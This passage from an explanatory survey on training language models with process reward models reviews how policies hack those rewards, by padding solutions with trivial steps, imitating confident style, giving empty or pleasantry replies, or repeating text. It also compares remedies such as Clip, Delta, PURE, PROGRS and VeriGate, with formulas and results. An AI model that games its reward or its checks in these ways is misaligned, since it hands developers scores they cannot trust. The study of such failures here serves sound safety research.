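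The harm was smaller when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and two small models. The flawed reward in the third row still lowered faithfulness in all ten comparisons with the exact reward, but by 0.017 to 0.096 instead of about 0.22 as in the original runs. They could not explain the difference.

They also tested the original models on five real access policies. Training on the exact reward gave scores of 0.740 and 0.745, not significantly higher than the untrained model's 0.728. The model that had learned to pad scored highest, at 0.779, because citing nearly every feature raised its recall more than it lowered its precision. The differences in overall score were within the margin of error, but even the exact formula did not penalize padding enough to expose it on these policies.

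## How do models exploit process rewards, and what prevents it?

Policies exploit process rewards mainly by padding their solutions with easy steps, imitating the style of good reasoning, or writing almost nothing. Which exploit appears depends on what the PRM measures and how training combines its scores. Changing the reward formula can stop padding, but the other two exploits are hard to prevent without a reliable check of the final answer.

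### Endless easy steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. The model received 5 points for a right answer, plus a score between 0 and 1 from a PRM for each step. The PRM had been trained on hard labels derived from sampled continuations.

With these weights, six trivial steps that score 0.9 each earn 5.4 points, more than a right answer. The policy soon exploited this. When asked for the tenth term of 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 although they contain no calculations. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. The emoji still earned 0.20, and the whole response earned 146.42.

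The trouble comes from adding up the scores, as with the restated line in the shirt problem. The high scores for the early steps are not exactly mistakes, since "Understand pattern" is not false.

Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.90% to 11.16% after one pass through the training data, whereas rewarding only right answers raised it to 30.58%. Normalizing the PRM scores delayed the drop but didn't prevent it. Accuracy was 29.66% after the second pass and 12.36% after the fifth, so a developer who evaluated the model only early in training would have missed the drop.

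Better labels evidently don't prevent this failure. *Stop Summation* reports an even faster collapse with a PRM trained on human labels. Training on the sum of its scores collapsed at update 25, even in a run that also used known answers for a tenth of the problems. By update 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

### Show and silence

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 problems using GRPO, with PRM scores as the only reward and no answer check. They tried two PRMs, which failed in opposite ways.

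The Skywork PRM predicts the chance that a solution will succeed, and the reward was its score after the last step. That reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but flawed mathematics.

To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained model's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's, and 0.472 for the reworded versions. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered their scores from a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, so rewording alone probably does not explain the drop. The remaining 57% of the gain is not evidence of better reasoning either, since accuracy stayed close to zero.

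The Qwen PRM checks each step for errors, and the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step. Within 100 updates, the policy was getting the maximum reward, but its accuracy had fallen to 0%. It answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

This PRM is good at detecting some errors. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question but left the solution alone, its score fell by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.45 for the larger Skywork PRM. But the opening sentence contains no error to detect. Each step of a solution is another chance for the policy to make a mistake, so a PRM that only penalizes errors favors responses that contain no mathematics.

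On a hard problem, a PRM that predicts success gives little reward for an opening with no content, because such an opening makes success no more likely. To earn more, the policy has to write something that resembles the solutions that usually succeed. Good mathematics would work, but a weak policy can much more easily imitate the confident wording and long derivations that tend to accompany it.

This explanation is plausible, but two training runs cannot establish it, since the PRMs also differ in size and training data. The test was also severe because the policy could solve almost none of the problems, which left little sound reasoning for either PRM to reward.

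### Limiting what extra steps can earn

Two obvious remedies for padding are to subtract a penalty for each step or to average the step scores. Gao and colleagues tested both on solutions they had padded by hand, and both could still favor the padding. Filler still raises the total when each added step scores more than the penalty, and it raises the average when it scores above the solution's existing average. If three steps score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, their average is 0.75, and repeating the last one three more times raises it to 0.85. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this kind of exploit in training, where the reward included an average over steps and the policy learned to split simple operations into many needless sub-steps.

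Gao and colleagues propose two better corrections, called Clip and Delta. Write $s_k$ for the PRM's score after step $k$ and $K$ for the number of steps. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.97 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.60 gets −0.30. The policy can therefore no longer increase its total reward by adding steps.

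Delta subtracts the score of the following step:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ s_k & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The rewards for the four steps are −0.10, −0.05, +0.95 and 0, which add up to 0.80, the score of the first step. Repeating the third step ten times doesn't change the total.

Potential-based shaping subtracts the score *before* a step, so Delta is not standard shaping and has no guarantee of preserving the best policy. It even seems to penalize progress, as the first two rewards are negative although the scores are rising. But PPO credits a step with all the rewards that follow it, and these add up to

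$$s_k + R,$$

where $R$ is the reward for the final answer. Each step before the last therefore gets credit for its own score and the result, and the scores of later steps cancel. Under exact shaping the PRM's score serves only as a baseline. Under Delta it still pushes the policy towards steps that the PRM likes, including those it likes by mistake.

The formula also leaves a small incentive to stall. Once the policy has solved the problem, stating the answer as the last step earns a credit of 5. If the policy adds a restatement that scores 0.95 before the answer, the restatement earns a credit of 5.95. Clipping the scores first removes this bonus, which may be why the combination did best.

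| Reward for the 1.5B model | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 |
| Right answers only | 30.58 |
| Right answers and an ORM's score | 30.57 |
| Right answers and PRM scores, after one pass | 11.16 |
| Right answers and PRM scores with Clip | 30.30 |
| Right answers and PRM scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Right answers and PRM scores with both | 31.44 |

Clip and Delta prevent the collapse, but the PRM then improves on a simple answer check by only 0.86 points. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the difference ranged from −0.42 to +0.86 points when the models always chose the most likely token, and from +0.4 to +1.8 points when they sampled tokens.

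### Crediting only the worst step

The method in *Stop Summation*, called PURE, replaces the sum of future scores with their minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w. \end{cases}$$

The table applies both rules to a failed attempt at the shirt problem, with invented scores from a PRM that gives wrong steps negative values.

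| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First find the discount, then the tax | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| The reduced price is 15 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| The tax is 10% of 20, which is 2 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| The total is 17 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing the step scores rewards the opening plan even though the solution fails, and ten more lines of planning would raise the first line's credit to 9.7. Taking the minimum instead means that extra planning does not affect the credit. However, the correct second line then gets the same penalty as the mistake, which loses some of the precision that step scores were meant to provide.

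PURE trained stably for more than 200 updates using PRM scores alone. The next table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks. In the last column, training used PRM scores on all 8,000 problems and known answers on about 800 of them.

| Starting model | Before training | Answers only | PRM only | PRM and one tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
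| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training on PRM scores alone worked about as well as training on known answers for all the problems, and runs that used a PRM needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. But every PRM-only run eventually ended in reward hacking. In the plotted run, the hacking began at update 270. The policy replied with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a pleasantry is scored as a harmless start, even if nothing follows it. The table reports results from the best saved checkpoint of each run, and finding that checkpoint requires problems with known answers.

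Adding answers for 800 problems, one tenth of the total, prevented this failure. The policy has no obvious way to distinguish these problems from the rest, so if it gave empty replies to everything, it would lose reward on those 800. The combination also gave the best averages. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat training on answers alone by 5.0 points, though 4.5 of those points came from a single benchmark, AMC 2023.

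Even a mixture of process and outcome rewards can fail if the process rewards are too large. In a run with doubled process rewards, answers that the checker accepted suddenly became long and repetitive at update 361, and training had collapsed by update 365. An answer checker accepts a right answer even when it is surrounded by repetition. Giving detected repetition a reward of zero did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

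### Letting the final answer overrule the steps

Another approach keeps the step scores but prevents them from making a wrong answer look good. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call their version PROGRS. It gives each solution an overall PRM score $S_i$ and subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions in the group, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$, from each wrong solution's score. Right solutions keep their full scores:

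$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \times \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \mu_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and three of the four attempts in a group are wrong, with an average PRM score of 0.6.

| Attempt | PRM score | Outcome advantage | With the raw score added | With PROGRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | +1.73 | +2.53 | +2.53 |
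| Wrong but fluent | 0.9 | −0.58 | +0.32 | −0.28 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.58 | +0.02 | −0.58 |
| Wrong and muddled | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.28 | −0.88 |

Training on raw scores reinforces two of the three wrong solutions. PROGRS penalizes all three, but the fluent one least. In a real example, a model had to maximize a ratio involving four positive numbers. It wrongly assumed the numbers were equal, but its reasoning from there was neat enough to score 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score of the wrong solutions in its group, reduced its bonus to 0.093.

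On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500. Without the subtraction, it reached 67.8%, slightly below the 68.4% from outcome-only training with the same number of attempts. At 7 billion parameters, PROGRS scored higher than the stronger outcome-only baseline on MATH-500 (81.5% vs. 77.3%) but lower on AMC 2023 (57.0% vs. 66.0%).

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract a number only from wrong solutions, which changes the average update by removing a general push towards wrong answers. This is probably why the subtraction works. They describe it as a way to reduce noise without changing the average update, which would be true if they subtracted the same number from every solution.

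PROGRS still depends on the PRM when every attempt fails, because the outcome advantages are then all zero. The fluent wrong solution in the table would get +0.30 and become more likely. A stricter rule gives process rewards only to right answers. In *H²R* (2026), a wrong answer gets 0 and a right one gets 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its process score. Accuracy was 45.65% with this rule, 41.30% with a softer version, and 39.13% when wrong answers could receive the full process reward. *ReCode* (2025) applies the same rule to programs, which get a process reward only if they pass their tests. The step scores can still distinguish good reasoning from bad among the programs that pass.

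This rule removes one of the main benefits of process rewards, which is learning from problems that the policy always fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training an agent, reports that a similar rule stopped reward hacking. It also warns that the policy learns nothing under such a rule if it almost never succeeds, and suggests starting with imitation, partial credit or easier tasks.

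*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the PRM only when every attempt at a problem fails. If some attempts succeed, the policy learns from the answers alone. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on the product of its PRM step scores got 14.2%. Restricting those scores to groups where every attempt failed raised this to 39.6%, about the same as the 39.8% from outcome rewards alone. The full method, which also varies the credit given to each step, reached 41.6%.

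Nothing checks the PRM in the groups where VeriGate uses it, so Agrawal and colleagues compared its scores with those of a second PRM on hard problems. The policy trained on the product of scores averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training but 0.03 from the second PRM, a clear sign of hacking. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so the better-looking steps had not yet led to more right answers.

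### Rewards that are never positive

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, change what the PRM predicts. Their method, conditional reward modeling, estimates the probability $h_t$ that step $t$ ruins a solution that was sound until then. The reward for the step is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t).$$

Suppose three steps have $h_t$ values of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.50. Their rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.69. The total, about −0.76, is the logarithm of 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.47, the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. A step with $h_t = 0$ gets a reward of 0 and every other step gets a negative reward, so padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise its total reward.

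Zhang and colleagues derive this reward from potential-based shaping and cite its guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. But that guarantee requires the final potential to be zero, and here it is the logarithm of the PRM's final estimate. When the method runs without known answers, that estimate is the entire objective, so the policy still gains from any wrong solution that the PRM overrates. The formula also has no separate penalty for an empty reply, which loses points only if the PRM has learned that such replies fail.

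Zhang and colleagues compared conditional rewards with other kinds of reward by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each and testing it on six mathematics benchmarks. Conditional rewards averaged 48.5% without known answers during training and 49.7% with them. An ordinary PRM averaged 36.9% without answers, and its policy wrote more and more repetitive text as its reward rose. PURE averaged 42.2% without answers, although this rerun may understate its performance. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% in *Stop Summation*, which used different training problems.

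Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model on the Math-Shepherd labels, which depend on known answers. They therefore relied on answer checks before reinforcement learning instead of during it, so these results do not show that process rewards can work without any known answers.

### Updating the scorer

Like PRIME, *Cooper* (2025) updates the reward model as the policy trains, and finds that this reduces reward hacking. It uses precise rule-based checks and an outside language model to produce new training examples for the reward model.

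Updating the judge can also create new exploits. In *V₁* (2026), a single model is rewarded both for writing solutions and for judging them, so it could gain by writing empty solutions that are easy to judge as wrong. To prevent this, the method trains judging only on pairs with at least one correct solution, as determined by running tests.

The table compares the remedies. "Answer check" means a reliable way to tell whether a final answer or program is right.

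| Remedy | Exploit it blocks | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip and Delta | Padding | An answer check, as tested | Steps that the PRM overrates |
| Credit for the worst step | Padding and endless planning | Answers for about a tenth of the problems | Empty replies without those answers; repetition around right answers |
| Subtracting the average score of wrong solutions | A general bonus for fluent wrong answers | An answer check on every problem | Fluent errors when every attempt fails |
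| Process reward only for right answers | Any process reward for a wrong answer | An answer check and regular successes | Right answers with bad reasoning that the PRM misses; no learning from total failure |
| PRM only when every attempt fails | PRM scores overruling the answer | An answer check on every problem | Hacking on the hardest problems |
| Conditional rewards | Padding | A PRM trained on reliable labels | Wrong solutions that the PRM overrates |
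| Updating the scorer | Exploits of outdated scores | A steady supply of reliable new labels | Exploits that the new labels also miss |

### Training without a reliable final check

Most of these remedies depend on an answer check, which essays and open-ended research lack. A trained model can replace the check, but the policy may learn to exploit that model too. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a policy trained against a neural answer checker began to exploit it after about 450 iterations. The replies the checker accepted included a single opening brace and long stretches of meaningless text. When a rule-based checker supplied the training reward instead, the reward continued to agree with GPT-4o's judgement.

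Training can fail even sooner when a PRM replaces the answer check. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tested three PRMs, including the one from *Stop Summation*, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model without known answers. All three runs collapsed within 40 updates, with accuracy falling from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2%. That is far fewer updates than PURE's 270, so a PRM that supports stable training in one set-up may not do so in another.

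Other attempts have gone better. Training with an unsupervised PRM made hacking rarer and milder than training with a supervised one, but did not eliminate it. In *ScalePRM*, one process-based reward trained without known answers produced a better policy than rewards from known answers. An outcome reward model in the same project worked until update 400, then failed suddenly. The policy had learned to follow its failed attempt with a different problem it had already solved, and the reward model gave the whole response the maximum score.

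The policy's own answers can also provide labels. *CoVerRL* (2026) treats the most common answer to a problem as correct and uses it to train the same model both to solve problems and to check solutions. In one run on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its rewards stayed more than 90% accurate. But a majority can share a mistake. If six of eight attempts at the shirt problem charge tax on the old price, the majority answer is 17, and using it as the label would penalize the two attempts that correctly got 16.50. The model may catch some of these errors when it checks solutions, but it learned to check from similar majority votes.

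Hacking can be detected without reference answers by scoring the policy's solutions with a second PRM, as Agrawal and colleagues did, or by rewording the solutions and scoring them again. Neither check is conclusive, because two PRMs may miss the same errors and a solution can be wrong however it is worded. For open-ended work, having people grade a sample of the policy's output is probably the most dependable option. They would have to do this often, since one of the collapses in *Stop Summation* took only five updates.
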